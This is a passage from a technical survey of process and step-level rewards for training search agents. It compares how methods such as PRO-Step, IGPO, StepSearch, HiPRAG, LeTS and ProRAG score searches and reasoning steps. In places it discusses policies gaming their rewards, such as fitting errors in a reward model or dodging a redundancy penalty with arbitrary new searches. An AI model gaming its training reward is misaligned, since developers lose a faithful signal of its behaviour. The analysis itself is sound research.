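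Fan and colleagues settle such cases with an error-propagation rule, which marks every step that depends on a wrong step as wrong too, until the policy corrects the mistake or turns to an unrelated part of the task. All of B is therefore incorrect. To test the rule, they had language models choose among eight attempts at questions from GAIA, a set of difficult web-research tasks, first by predicted success and then by step labels. Dropping the rule lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9% with one judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% with a third, weaker one. The percentages correspond to a test set of 53 questions, so the largest change is only seven questions, which is weak evidence for either convention.

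### The reference answer in the labeller's prompt

QwQ-32B receives the reference answer and the whole trajectory, including the steps after the one it is labelling, so hindsight could bias its labels. It may be more likely to find fault with C's first step because C ended wrongly, and to overlook the confusion of producer and director in B because B ended correctly. Both errors would shift the soundness labels toward the outcome in cases where the two should differ.

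The criteria offer some protection against labels that simply follow the outcome. Unlike the instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave ReasonRAG's judge, they don't include whether the reasoning leads to the right answer. QwQ-32B also found unsound steps in many trajectories that ended correctly, so it doesn't simply copy the outcome. A direct test would be to label the same steps with and without the reference answer and count how many labels change. Without such a test, it seems safest to treat PRO-Step's labels for intermediate steps as partly independent of the outcome, and its labels for answers as much less independent.

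The trained scorer has less information than the labeller. It receives neither the reference answer nor the later steps, so it can reproduce a label influenced by hindsight only by guessing how the trajectory will end, as a value model does. The labeller could also judge a query by whether it had retrieved the right page, but in the scorer's tree search prompt, the step being scored ends at the query, before any results, so the scorer has to predict whether the query will succeed.

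### How reliable the labels are

Kim's team read 50 trajectories and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel 500 steps held out from the scorer's training. It returned valid labels for 499 and agreed with QwQ-32B on 402 of those (80.6%).

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two labellers who both call most steps good will often agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

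$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept its overall share of "good" labels but assigned them at random. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. QwQ-32B labelled 55% of the audited steps good and Claude 51%, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.51 + 0.45 × 0.49, or about 0.50. This gives a κ of (0.806 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.61, at the bottom of the "substantial" range on a common scale.

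The average conceals large differences between types of step.

| Type of step | Share of training steps | Labelled good | Agreement in the audit | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 28.3% | 46.5% | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 71.2% | 71.4% | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning only | 0.5% | 26.3% | 56.0% | 0.12 |

Agreement is highest on answers, which are short and easy to compare with a reference. If Claude's prompt also included the reference answer, the 0.82 may partly reflect that comparison. On pure reasoning steps, the two models agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The audit contained only 50 of these steps, so the true κ could plausibly be anywhere from below zero to about 0.4.

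Kim and colleagues defend the labels by noting that reasoning steps make up only a tenth of the audit, and that answers and searches contribute most to the scorer's training. Reasoning-only steps are even rarer in the training data, at 547 of 109,664. But this count leaves out most of the reasoning, because a typical search step contains a thought followed by a query, and the labeller has to judge both. If models disagree about whether a thought adds anything new, some of that disagreement probably carries over into the search steps and may help to explain their κ of 0.52.

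Both audits also used PRO-Step's own criteria. They show that different readers apply the rubric in roughly the same way, but they would not reveal a fault in the rubric. For instance, a search made to confirm a doubtful answer may count as bad because it adds no information, and two careful readers could agree on that label.

### Choosing among 128 trajectories

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the scores help select answers. They sampled 128 trajectories per question for 500 questions from PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and compared their scorer with VersaPRM, which was built for many domains, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was built for mathematics. A majority vote ignores the scores and takes the most common answer. A weighted vote counts each trajectory in proportion to its lowest step score, so one bad step can remove a trajectory's influence. The table gives the F1 scores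 with all 128 trajectories.

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.9 | 54.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted vote, VersaPRM | 43.4 | 53.9 | 49.5 |
| Weighted vote, PRO-Step's PRM | 46.5 | 59.5 | 50.8 |

A third method, best-of-N, takes the single trajectory with the highest score. With both outside scorers, its results got worse as the number of candidates grew, and often fell below the majority vote. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the scorers checking whether reasoning is coherent but not whether the passages support it. A larger pool is more likely to contain a fluent trajectory built on an invented fact, and one such trajectory is enough to make best-of-N fail. PRO-Step's scorer did better, beating the majority vote by 4.9 points on HotpotQA and coming within 0.2 points of it on the other two sets. Its scores were therefore more useful for weighting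 many trajectories than for picking one.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking evidence. PRO-Step's scorer had been trained on search trajectories in the same format, many of them for HotpotQA questions, while the other two scorers had not been trained on this kind of material. The gain was largest on HotpotQA. A better control would train scorers on the same search task and vary only the source of their labels.

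### RAG-Gym's comparison of labels

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, came closer to this control with a framework called RAG-Gym. At each point in a trajectory, the policy proposes several next actions, each a query or an answer. GPT-4o ranks them by three criteria:

- Sufficiency: if the passages already support an answer, answering is better than searching again.
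- Utility: a query should be precise and directly relevant to the question.
- Non-redundancy: a query that could bring new information is better than a rephrased old one.

The rankings are converted into preference pairs for training a critic, a model that scores proposed actions. The training loss is $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the critic's scores for the better and the worse action, so the critic learns to score the better action higher by a wider margin. At each step of a run, the policy normally proposes ten actions, and the system carries out the one the critic scores highest.

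The researchers trained other critics on different signals and used them to guide searches on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The critic trained on GPT-4o's labels reached 57.9 F1, the one trained only on final outcomes reached 55.6, and the one trained on rollout labels reached 49.6. Xiong and colleagues attribute the rollout critic's low score to the policy's ability to answer some questions correctly whatever it searches for. If the policy remembers that the director is Norwegian, it will answer "Norway" after almost any query, and those queries will all be labeled good. Such shortcuts are less common in mathematics, which may be why the Qwen team found rollout labels slightly better than a judge's labels for choosing answers to math problems.

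GPT-4o's advantage over the outcome-only critic is much smaller, at 2.3 points. GPT-4o was a far stronger model than the 8-billion-parameter policy, so some of its advantage may come from superior knowledge rather than from the kind of label. Its criteria only partly concern soundness, because they cover whether the next action is good but not whether the policy's thought is true.

The outcome affects RAG-Gym's data in a different way, because Xiong and colleagues keep only trajectories that end in the right answer. B would pass this filter, and GPT-4o would then have to rank the next actions after the model had already settled on the wrong person. The filter would discard C, including its sound first step.

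The rankings matched human judgement fairly well. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, agreement with medically trained members of the team reached 85.8%. A critic trained on one model's trajectories could also guide another model, raising GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA from 76.8% to 78.1%. The gain is only about 17 questions out of 1,273, but it is consistent with the idea that a step's quality depends less on the model that continues from it than its value does. When the policy proposed 20 actions per step instead of 15, accuracy on MedQA fell from 72.8% to 71.2%, probably because a larger pool contains more bad actions that the critic overrates.

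### Med-PRM and the choice of evidence

Rollouts can also undervalue good steps. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Med-PRM* that a sound early step on a hard medical case may score zero because none of the sampled continuations reaches the right diagnosis. They instead have a large language model label each step using the question, the reference answer and retrieved medical documents, and then train an 8-billion-parameter scorer on these labels. The scorer also receives the documents, which take up as much as three quarters of its input.

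Med-PRM retrieves documents for the checker, using the question and a piece of finished reasoning as the query, and the policy itself doesn't search. A claim that the policy made from memory can therefore count as supported, though it would count as a hallucination in PRO-Step. Med-PRM's standard suits a patient, who mainly needs the claim to be true, while PRO-Step's suits a reader who wants to trace an answer to its sources and so needs the policy to have found the support itself.

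Yun and colleagues report that their curated training data cost less than $20. Choosing the solution their scorer rated highest gave an average accuracy of 72.6% across seven medical benchmarks, compared with 69.5% for MedS3, a medical system that takes its step labels from rollouts. They also used their scorer to select training data for the policy, so the better labels may not explain the whole gap.

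### Benchmarks for step judges

All of these scorers learn from a language model's judgements, and several benchmarks now test how good those judgements are. In *AgentProcessBench*, two experts independently labelled each of 8,509 steps and reached a κ of 0.77, which suggests that people can apply a definition of a good step consistently. The experts could consult labels from three models, but a separate group that worked without the models' labels agreed with the final labels on 84% of the steps it checked.

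Language models did less well. Of 20 judges, the one with the highest average accuracy matched the human labels on 75.8% of HotpotQA steps and 79.7% of GAIA steps. Qwen3-8B, about the size of PRO-Step's scorer, matched them on 59.7% and 45.9%, even when it reasoned before answering. Larger models generally did better, as *ToolPRMBench* (2026) also found for agents that use a wider range of tools. Training also helped. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the labelled trajectories, its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

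Fan and colleagues found that the judges they studied in most detail labelled too many steps correct, which makes PRO-Step's default of "bad" look sensible. These judges had particular trouble with neutral steps, such as a reasonable query that finds nothing, and often labelled them correct. PRO-Step has only two labels, and neither fits a neutral step. *ARBOR* (2026) argues more generally that search quality doesn't fit into separate categories of right and wrong. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes one response, a scorer called PPR that judges steps by explicit principles such as correctness, relevance and consistency.

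Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, used a stricter test. They took trajectories from research agents, inserted one error into each and asked judges to score both versions. A judge passed only if it scored the original higher, and ties counted as failures. When judges scored whole trajectories, the highest pass rates were 45.7% for reasoning errors and 54.5% for tool-use errors. Judges had particular difficulty noticing when a step misrepresented its evidence or went beyond it, which is the ability most needed to score soundness.

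With a rubric, judging individual steps raised GPT-5.4's detection of process errors from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. This supports the basic design of PRO-Step, in which the scorer judges each step separately. Accuracy fell again when a judge had to pick the original from a group containing four to seven faulty versions, which fits the weakness of best-of-N in PRO-Step's reranking test. The judges all date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models may well do better.

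*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that scores answers without a reference answer. The judge receives the question, the retrieved documents and an answer with citations. It checks whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether several sources support it, whether those sources are independent, and whether the answer deals properly with any conflict between them. The first failed check determines the score.

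The check for independence catches an error the other scorers would probably miss. In 256 answers from a commercial search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness test, a third cited several web pages that drew on one original source. Each citation could support the claim, but together they falsely suggested independent confirmation. A 4-billion-parameter scorer trained on these checks scored 83.9% of the 1,160 test cases exactly right, so judging evidence doesn't require knowing the right answer. However, Zhao and colleagues deliberately wrote most of the difficulties into the cases, and natural ones may be less clear-cut. The benchmark also covers only one round of searching and scores the answer as a whole.

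Medicine has the largest set of expert-reviewed labels. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, inserted errors into medical reasoning and had 86 physicians review the results, producing 113,910 labelled steps. In one case, which closely resembles trajectory B, one step includes an invented laboratory result and later steps rely on it, but the final diagnosis is still correct. On a measure that averages F1 for sound and unsound steps, the best general-purpose model scored 75.4%, while an 8-billion-parameter scorer trained on similar examples reached 86.6%.

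Even the trained scorer missed nearly half of the errors in which the reasoning skipped a necessary step, and about a third of those in which it left out a safety check. Adding training examples with these faults raised the detection rates by 7.4 and 20.2 points, respectively. The same problem would arise in search, which Zheng and colleagues did not study. If a film had two directors and the policy looked up only one, the passages could support every claim it wrote, and a scorer that checks claims one at a time would miss the omission.

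## Scoring a search by what it adds

Trajectory C's repeated search uses a clear query and retrieves relevant passages, but it leaves the policy with exactly the information it had before.

Search usefulness is how much information a search adds that the policy needs for the question and does not yet have. Relevance depends only on how well the passages fit the query, even if the policy has already read them. Soundness concerns what the policy writes, not what the search returns. B's search for the producer's birthplace returns new facts, but about the wrong person, so it isn't useful either. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the novelty of retrieved information and its effectiveness, and combines the two.

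Useless searches take time and can also lower accuracy. In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model make a fixed number of searches per question. On Natural Questions, a single-hop test set, one search gave nearly the best accuracy. On Bamboogle, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell.

### Coverage of the needed passages

If developers know which passages a question requires, they can measure how much closer each search comes to them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, give search $t$ the reward

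$$r_t = (M_t - M_{t-1}) - \frac{d_t}{k}$$

$M_t$ measures how well the searches so far have covered the needed passages. For each needed passage, the software finds the most similar passage that any search up to and including $t$ has returned, and $M_t$ is the average of these similarities. The similarity measure compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. $M_t$ starts at 0 and never falls, so the first term, which the paper calls information gain, counts only improvements. The second term is a redundancy penalty, in which $d_t$ is the number of the search's $k$ passages that an earlier search already returned.

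Answering the film question takes two passages, the film's page and the director's page. The similarities in the table are invented, and each search returns three passages. Either of the last two rows could follow the first search.

| Search | Gain | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film's director: finds the film's page (similarity 1) and something slightly like the director's page (0.1) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
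| The same search again | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Director's birthplace: finds the director's page, but the film's page also comes back | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Producer's birthplace: finds a page a little like the director's (0.2) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The reward separates C's repeated search and B's misdirected one from the searches the question needs. It also penalizes repetition heavily, because the gains in a trajectory add up to at most 1, while each repeated search can subtract as much as 1. The search for the director's birthplace loses most of its reward because it returned one passage that had already been retrieved, and the policy can't fully control which passages a search returns.

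The method requires annotated evidence, which limits it to datasets such as MuSiQue. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reference queries for each part of a question, and added a reward at the end of the trajectory for word overlap with those queries. They trained on about 19,000 questions with PPO. Averaged over four multi-hop test sets, the 7-billion-parameter base model reached an EM of 36.2%, versus 32.2% for PPO rewarded only on the answer's F1. More than half of that gain came from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 3-billion-parameter model improved much more, from 17.9% to 29.4%.

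It is less clear which term is responsible. Removing the penalty from the 7-billion-parameter system lowered the average to 31.5%, while removing the gain lowered it only to 34.0%. But on the smaller model, PPO with only the gain added reached 29.8%, while PPO with only the penalty added reached 19.0%. A policy can avoid repetition by searching for anything it hasn't searched for yet, so the penalty probably helps little unless another reward steers the policy toward the right passages.

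### A rise in the probability of the answer

Information gain can also mean a change in what the policy believes. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), measure how much each turn raises the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer:

$$r_t = \log p_t - \log p_{t-1}, \qquad \log p_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi(a_j \mid x, s_{\le t}, a_{<j})$$

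Here $a_1,\dots,a_L$ are the tokens of the reference answer, and $\pi$ is the probability the policy gives each one, given the trajectory so far and the answer's earlier tokens. Averaging over the tokens keeps length alone from lowering an answer's score. After each turn, the software appends the reference answer to the trajectory and computes its probability, so the policy doesn't have to generate any rollouts. The calculation lengthens a training step by less than 0.02%.

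Suppose the probability of "Norway" is 0.10 at the start, 0.45 after the first search and 0.46 after the second. The reward is log(0.45/0.10), or about 1.50, for the first search and log(0.46/0.45), or about 0.02, for the second. The paper introduces the reward as the increase in probability, which would be 0.35 and 0.01, but the formula uses logarithms for numerical stability. With logarithms, the reward depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. A rise from 0.01 to 0.045 also gives a reward of about 1.50, although the policy is still very unlikely to answer correctly.

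The measure resembles a change in step value, but it is based on the policy answering immediately instead of continuing to search. It can therefore give too little credit to a search that finds a bridge entity. Learning the director's name might raise the probability of "Norway" only from 0.10 to 0.12, because the policy still doesn't know where that person was born. That search would earn 0.02, and the next one, which finds the birthplace, would get most of the credit. IGPO compensates by adding the rewards of all later turns, including the final answer's, to each turn's training signal. It first rescales the gains against the average for the group of attempts, as GRPO does with rewards. A turn with a gain of 0.02 will therefore usually count as negative by itself, even though it brought the policy slightly closer to the answer.

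Search B remains a problem for IGPO. If the policy confuses the producer with the director, reading that the producer is Norwegian sharply raises the probability it assigns to the correct answer, "Norway". IGPO then rewards the search as if it had found the right person, even though it added nothing the question needs. StepSearch gives the same search almost no reward.

Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with IGPO averaged an F1 of 60.2 across seven test sets, compared with 51.9 for GRPO trained only on the final answer. With 3 billion parameters, the scores were 48.9 and 32.3. Wang, Dai and colleagues attribute the smaller model's larger gain to questions that a weak model always gets wrong. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score zero, but IGPO can still reward the attempts that came closer. When trained on information gain without the final-answer reward,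 the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5 and the 3-billion-parameter model 34.6, both slightly above GRPO.

The paper concludes from this that the reward is hard for the policy to exploit. The result does show that training can rely on this reward alone without collapsing, but F1 doesn't measure how many of the rewarded searches were like B's.

In *CIGPO* (2026), a related system, total information gain averaged 4.06 in 1,811 trajectories with mostly correct answers and 2.10 in 1,251 with entirely wrong ones. Evidence can thus bring a policy closer to the right answer even when its final answer is wrong. The paper cautions that the gap between the two averages may reflect easier questions rather than better searching.

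*IG-Search* (2026) compares the answer's probability given the real passages with its average probability given randomly sampled ones. This helps separate what the passages contribute from the effect of having more text. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gain to decide which partly finished trajectories to continue.

### Whether the search was necessary

A search is also useless if the policy already knew the answer from its training. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks for this and for the opposite mistake, relying on memory when a search was needed. It has the policy divide its reasoning into marked steps, each of which may include a search and ends in a conclusion.

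To detect a needless search, the software gives the query to the policy as a separate question, with no retrieved passages. The search was needless if GPT-4.1 mini judges that the answer means the same thing as the conclusion the policy reached after searching. To detect a missing search, GPT-5 mini checks the facts and logic of each step that didn't use one, and a step with an error counts as a missing search. In a manual check of 200 trajectories, the detector for needless searches was right 98.3% of the time and the detector for missing searches 95.6%.

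The reward for the whole trajectory is

$$R = A(1-\lambda_f) + \lambda_f F + \lambda_p A F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer is correct and $F$ is 1 if the format is correct; each is otherwise 0. $N_{\text{good}}$ is the number of steps, out of $N$, that neither detector flagged. The main experiments set $\lambda_f$ to 0.2 and $\lambda_p$ to 0.4. A correct, well-formatted trajectory with three good steps out of four earns 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. A well-formatted trajectory with a wrong answer earns 0.2, however good its steps were, so C's sound first search gets no bonus. The detectors evaluate single steps, but the reward is one number for the whole trajectory, so GRPO gives a needless search the same advantage as the good steps around it.

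The table compares models that Wu and colleagues trained with and without the bonus for good steps. Accuracy is the share of answers that contain the reference answer. The needless rate is the share of steps with a search that didn't need it, and the missing rate is the share of steps without a search that needed one.

| Model and algorithm | Steps the bonus covers | Accuracy | Needless searches | Missing searches |
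|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, GRPO | None | 61.2% | 5.2% | 43.3% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | All | 67.2% | 2.3% | 32.6% |
| 3 billion, PPO | None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| 3 billion, PPO | With a search | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| 3 billion, PPO | Without a search | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| 3 billion, PPO | All | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

The paper's abstract reports a drop in needless searches from over 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from baselines in earlier work. With the same model and algorithm, the drop is from 5.2% to 2.3%. Even after training, almost a third of the steps without a search contained an error.

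Most of HiPRAG's accuracy gain seems to come from its detector for missing searches. On the smaller model, that detector alone accounts for 4.0 of the 4.8 points gained, while discouraging needless searches alone slightly lowered accuracy and made missing searches more common. The missing-search detector is essentially a fact-checker, so the gains may depend as much on whether the policy's claims are true as on whether its searches are useful. The needless-search rates in the fourth and sixth rows match to one decimal place on all seven test sets, which suggests a copying error, so the comparison between those two rows is uncertain.

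HiPRAG's test for needless searches covers what the policy remembers from training but not what it has already read. If the policy can't name the film's director from memory, its separate answer will be wrong, and C's repeated search will count as necessary. HiPRAG also rewards a policy for stating a true fact from memory, while PRO-Step would mark that statement as a hallucination.

AutoSearch treats a search as unnecessary if the policy could already have answered correctly. After each search, the policy writes a provisional answer, and the system penalises searches made after the first correct one. In an ablation on a 3-billion-parameter model, Sun, Chong and colleagues removed the efficiency rewards and penalties. Searches per question rose from 1.36 to 3.28, while average EM fell from 44.3% to 43.3%, so the extra searches were mostly wasted. But a correct provisional answer can be a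 lucky guess. If the policy correctly guesses "Norway" before it has identified the director, the system penalises the search that would have supplied the evidence.

### Comparison with other attempts or a plan

*LeTS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the passages that different searches retrieve, so it needs neither annotated passages nor a judge. If an attempt gives exactly the right answer, each of its searches earns 1 minus its largest overlap with an earlier search in the same attempt. *LeTS* calculates overlap the same way as *TreePS-RAG*, so a search that retrieves the same passages as an earlier one earns 0.

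When an attempt ends in a wrong answer, the system scores its searches by comparing what they found with what a successful attempt found. It pairs the searches in the two attempts one to one so that the total overlap is as large as possible, and each search's score is its overlap with its partner. C's first search retrieves the same page as A's first search, so it can earn credit even though C failed. But C's repeat search also retrieves that page, and only one of the two can be paired with A's search. The total overlap is the same either way, so the rule doesn't favour the original over the repeat.

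These scores then adjust the ordinary GRPO advantage $A_i$ of attempt $i$:

$$A_{i,j} = \left(1 + \mathrm{sgn}(A_i)\,\lambda\,\hat{r}_{i,j}\right)A_i$$

$\hat{r}_{i,j}$ is the score of search $j$ after subtracting the attempt's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If C makes only two searches, scored 1 and 0, their normalized scores are +1 and −1. C's advantage was −1.41, so the better search is still penalized, with an advantage of −1.27 compared with −1.55 for the worse one.

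B could also cause problems in LeTS, which treats any attempt with the right answer as an example for the others to follow. If B were the only successful attempt, another attempt would get a higher reward for looking up the producer than for looking up the director.

With 7 billion parameters, LeTS averaged an EM of 41.6% on four multi-hop test sets, compared with 39.0% for ReSearch, which rewards only the outcome. Most of this difference comes from Bamboogle, where LeTS gained 8.8 points, or 11 of 125 questions. The average gain on the other three sets was only about half a point. The fall in searches per question, from 3.01 to 2.08, is more convincing because it appeared on all four sets.

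Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-P1*, compare each attempt with a plan. Before training, a strong language model that knows the right answer writes a short reference plan for each question. For the film question, the plan would be to find the director and then the director's country of birth. During training, another language model counts how many of the plan's steps the attempt covered, in any order. The score is

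$$S_{\text{ref}} = \frac{n_{\text{covered}}}{n_{\text{plan}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{covered}}}{n_{\text{actions}}}$$

An attempt that covers both steps in two searches scores 1. With a third, repeated search, it scores 2/3. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the second factor, and without it the extra search would not lower the score.

There may be more than one good way to answer a question, so the policy also writes its own plan at the start. A second score measures how good that plan was and how well the policy carried it out, and the attempt receives the higher of the two scores. This avoids penalizing a policy that finds a better route than the reference plan, but it also lets the policy score well without covering the reference steps.

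The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% accuracy on seven test sets, compared with 39.6% for Search-R1. Its average fell to 42.0% without the reference plan and to 44.2% without its own plan. Search-P1 also gives partial credit for wrong answers, which accounts for some of the gain over Search-R1. The evaluator agreed with people on 94.5% of its judgments about which steps an attempt had covered.

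None of these six methods trains a process reward model. StepSearch and LeTS apply fixed rules to the retrieved passages, and IGPO and AutoSearch use the policy's own probabilities or provisional answers. HiPRAG and Search-P1 prompt existing language models as judges. All six need a reference answer for each training question, but only StepSearch needs annotated passages. Search-P1 uses machine-written plans instead.

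### Searches that rule something out or confirm it

Some searches are useful even though they don't find a passage the question needs. Suppose two directors share a name, one born in Norway and one in Sweden, and the policy assigns them equal probability of having made the film. It looks up the Swedish director's films and this one isn't on the list, which gives it a reason to reject Sweden as the answer.

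The strength of that reason depends on how complete the list is. If the list would include one of that director's films 90% of the time, the probability of the Norwegian director rises from 0.50 to 0.91, but if it would include one only 30% of the time, the probability rises to just 0.59. Failing to find a film is therefore weak evidence when the retriever returns only three passages and could easily have missed the right one.

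In a confirming search, by contrast, the policy has already found a page that gives the director's birthplace as Norway, and it looks for a second source in case the page is wrong. If the second page agrees, the policy's answer doesn't change. The table shows how each method would score the two searches, assuming both return new passages.

| Method | Ruling out the Swedish director | Confirming the birthplace |
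|---|---|---|
| StepSearch | About 0 | About 0 |
| IGPO, before rescaling | 0.16 to 0.60, if the policy updates correctly | About 0.02 |
| HiPRAG | Necessary, unless the policy already knew | Necessary, unless the policy already knew |
| AutoSearch | Penalty if the policy had already answered "Norway" | Penalty |
| LeTS, in a successful attempt | Full reward | Full reward |
| Search-P1, reference score | Falls from 1 to 2/3 | Falls from 1 to 2/3 |

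IGPO handles the first search best, because it measures a change in belief rather than whether the search found a particular page. LeTS rewards both searches, but it would also reward retrieving any unrelated page in a successful attempt. StepSearch would subtract up to 1 for the confirming search if it returned passages that the policy had already seen. Wang, Zheng and colleagues defend such penalties by reporting that repeated confirmatory queries wasted the search budget and made hallucinations worse. That is a fair reason to penalize running the same query twice, but a weaker reason to penalize consulting an independent source.

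All six methods score a search after its result is known, but the value of checking a page depends on what the search might have found. Suppose one page in ten is false. In nine cases, the second page agrees with the first, and IGPO's reward is about 0.02. In the tenth, the first page had led the policy to favor "Sweden", and the second raises the probability of "Norway" from 0.05 to 0.80, for a reward of 2.77. The average is about 0.30, so IGPO could teach a policy to check its sources if false pages appeared often enough in training. Most of these systems train on Wikipedia, where outright false pages are rare, so a policy would mostly learn that checking wastes a search. It could then fail to check sources on the open web, where false pages are more common.

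## Combining step scores with the final answer

How developers combine a step score with the outcome reward matters little when the two agree. The two disagree about B, which reaches "Norway" through a mistaken step, and about C, which starts well but ends in "Sweden". The combination rule determines which of these steps training makes more probable.

Suppose a scorer gives A's two steps 0.9 and 0.9, B's 0.2 and 0.8, and C's 0.9 and 0.4, treating C's repeated search and misreading as one step. The table compares the outcome reward with five ways of adding these scores to it. Rules that need a weight for the step scores use 0.3.

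| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Step reward only if the answer is right | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Separately normalised advantages, for each step | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.19, 0.83 | −1.18, −1.72 |
| Filtering by answer and by step score | Keep both steps | Keep the second step | Discard |
| Ranking first steps that lead to equally good answers | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred |

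### Weighted sums

A weighted sum adds the mean step score, multiplied by a weight $w$, to the outcome reward. The mean scores are 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.65 for C, so A outranks B at any positive weight. C outranks B only if $0.65w > 1 + 0.5w$, so a developer who wants to rank C's well-reasoned wrong answer above B's lucky correct one would need a weight above about 6.7.

GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so ranking another response above B isn't enough to discourage B. At a weight of 0.3, B's advantage falls from 0.71 to 0.58. The advantage stays positive until the weight exceeds about 1.8, and it applies to every token in B, including those that confuse the producer with the director.

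Developers can also attach each score to its own step. In StepSearch, Wang, Zheng and colleagues apply each search's reward to the tokens of that round, and the rewards for the answer and the search keywords to the last token. PPO credits a step with its own reward and those that follow, so a good first search can earn reward even if the answer is wrong. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* compares several reward signals and placements under matched training conditions, and finds that both the signal and its placement affect training.

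### ProRAG's two advantages

*ProRAG* uses a trained PRM twice, to filter training data and to supply a reward. The training has four stages and starts from Qwen3-8B.

The first stage teaches the model to write separate, recognisable steps. Its 109,000 examples come from MuSiQue, with reasoning written by GPT-4o.

The second stage trains the PRM. A tree search explores 728 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, running 200 simulations per question and sampling up to five alternative steps at a time. The search values each step by the right answers it leads to, so B's first step could get a high value. The PRM learns from GPT-4o's comparisons rather than from these values. GPT-4o compares sibling steps (alternative continuations of the same trajectory) and picks the more logically valid one. This produced 8,255 pairs, and human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 96% of a sample of 50. The loss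 is the same as for RAG-Gym's critic, $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the PRM's scores for the better and the worse step. If the PRM gives A's first step 1.5 and B's 0.5, the loss is 0.31, and if it reverses the scores, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore pushes the PRM toward giving the producer mistake a lower score, whereas ReARTeR's rollout labels could push it the other way.

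This loss depends only on the difference between sibling steps' scores. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so it doesn't determine what a score of 0 means or make scores comparable between different points in a trajectory. The later stages rely on both a meaningful zero and comparable scores. They may still work, because one network scores every step and probably gives similar steps similar scores, but the pairwise labels don't guarantee this.

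In the third stage, the policy makes several attempts at each question. The filter keeps only attempts with the right answer, and within those only steps that score above a threshold, such as 0. The policy is then fine-tuned further on the remaining examples, about 105,000 in total. With a threshold of 0.5 for the film example, the filter removes B's first step but keeps its second, so the policy is trained to continue from the mistake. The filter also discards C's sound first step because C's answer is wrong.

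The last stage is reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions with eight attempts each. The outcome reward is the answer's F1 plus a format bonus, and the step reward is the PRM's score plus another format bonus. ProRAG normalises the two rewards separately within the group and then adds them:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i^{\text{out}} - \mu^{\text{out}}}{\sigma^{\text{out}}} + \beta\,\frac{r_{i,t}^{\text{step}} - \mu^{\text{step}}}{\sigma^{\text{step}}}$$

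Here $i$ is the attempt, $t$ is the step, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for each reward. Every token in a step receives that step's total. Normalising the outcome and step rewards separately removes the effect of the PRM's arbitrary scale, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. If all eight attempts fail equally badly, their outcome advantages are zero, but the model can still learn from the step scores.

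In the film example, normalising over all six steps gives B's first step a soundness score of −1.73 and an outcome score of 0.71. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the total is 0.19, so training still makes the mistake slightly more probable. The total turns negative once $\beta$ exceeds 0.41. C's first step has a positive advantage only if $\beta$ is above 1.8. That threshold is lower for harder questions, because a failed attempt is penalised less when most attempts fail. With one success in eight, a step with the same normalised soundness score as C's would need a $\beta$ of only about 0.49.

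The paper tested six values of $\beta$ and averaged the results over five test sets.

| β | Average EM | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.3 | 46.7 |
| 0.1 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| 0.3 | 40.7 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 39.2 | 47.7 |
| 0.7 | 38.5 | 47.1 |
| 0.9 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The paper attributes the decline above 0.3 to errors in the PRM, which the policy increasingly learns to fit. This explanation is plausible, and the curve is smooth enough to suggest that the decline is real. Even at 0.9, though, the result was no worse than with the outcome reward alone.

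Another comparison in the paper helps show how much each of the PRM's two uses contributes. The table gives average F1 after reinforcement learning from two starting points.

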